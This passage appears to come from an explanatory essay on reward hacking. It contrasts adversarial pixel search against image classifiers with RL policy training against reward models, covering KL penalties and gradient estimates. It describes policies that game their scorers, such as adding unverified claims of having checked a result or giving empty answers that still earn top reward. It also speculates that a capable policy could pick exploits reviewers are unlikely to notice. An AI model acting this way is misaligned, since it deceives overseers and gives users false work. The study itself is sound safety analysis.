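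Grace gives an economic reason to expect fewer extreme maximizers. If maximizers tend to do unwanted things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed systems. A household robot, for example, could work from a very large set of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, without looking for strange new ways to achieve a tidy house. Grace adds that buyers may still choose more goal-directed systems than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on other people.

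### Where pixel search and policy training differ

A policy's starting distribution makes gibberish unlikely, much as an image generator's makes static unlikely, but it can also make plausible errors more likely on hard tasks. Suppose the starting model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts and a convincing wrong one once in a thousand. In 100,000 attempts, it will produce about 100 convincing wrong solutions and probably no correct ones. If the reward model scores both kinds equally well, training will reinforce wrong solutions long before the policy produces a correct one.

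Policy gradients also give the optimizer less information than pixel gradients do. An estimate of the gradient for an image of $n$ values, made from the effects of $k$ small changes in random, independent directions, has a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/n}$ with the true gradient. For 150,528 values and 1,500 changes, the cosine is about 0.1, so a small step along the estimate raises the score about a tenth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Having less gradient information gives much less protection against exploits that a policy can find by trial and error. The one-pixel search used only the classifier's scores and needed at most 50,000 queries per class. A training run of 2,000 batches with 256 responses each queries the reward model 512,000 times.

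The KL penalty is even more uneven in its effect, strongly discouraging text the starting model would almost never write, such as gibberish, but only weakly discouraging a common phrase that the reward model happens to score highly. If a policy always writes responses with some property that the starting model's responses have with probability $q$, and changes nothing else, its KL divergence is $-\log q$. Always including a sentence that the starting model adds to 1% of its answers, such as a claim to have checked the result, therefore gives a divergence of 4.6, whether or not the claim is true. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a reward gain of 0.23 points is enough to offset the penalty.

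Confidence has a ceiling and a Bradley-Terry reward has none, which usually makes a classifier the gentler target. The slope of a class's confidence with respect to its logit is $p(1 - p)$, or about 0.0001 once confidence reaches 99.99%, so further increases in the logit bring almost no gain. If a developer keeps the reward between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \le e^{1/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

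With $\beta$ at 0.05, no response can become more than about 485 million times as likely as at the start. If the total probability of gibberish started below $10^{-12}$, it would stay below 0.05%. But the bound doesn't guarantee good answers. Qwen's process reward model gave its top score of 1.0 to a policy that answered every problem with the same empty opening sentence.

A fooling image has to work only once, for one target, while a policy earns its reward over many prompts. Training therefore favours tricks that work widely over patterns that need a separate search for every prompt. This makes the policy's exploits simpler than the arrangements of dots in fooling images and, in one respect, easier to catch. If a trick appears in 1% of responses, someone who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in one response in 10,000, the chance is only 3%, but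 such a rare trick adds little to the average reward unless each use earns an enormous score. Reviewers may still not recognize a trick when they see it.

The last difference could make capable policies a considerably bigger problem than pixel searches. A pixel search gets information about the classifier only through gradients or queries. A policy might learn what its scorer rewards, then use that knowledge to choose a new exploit for an unseen prompt. It could skip much of the trial and error and prefer exploits that reviewers are unlikely to notice. The same knowledge could help a policy with good aims recognize where the score is wrong and avoid exploiting the error. Fooling images provide no evidence about which outcome is more likely, because a pixel search has neither aims nor a model of the scorer.
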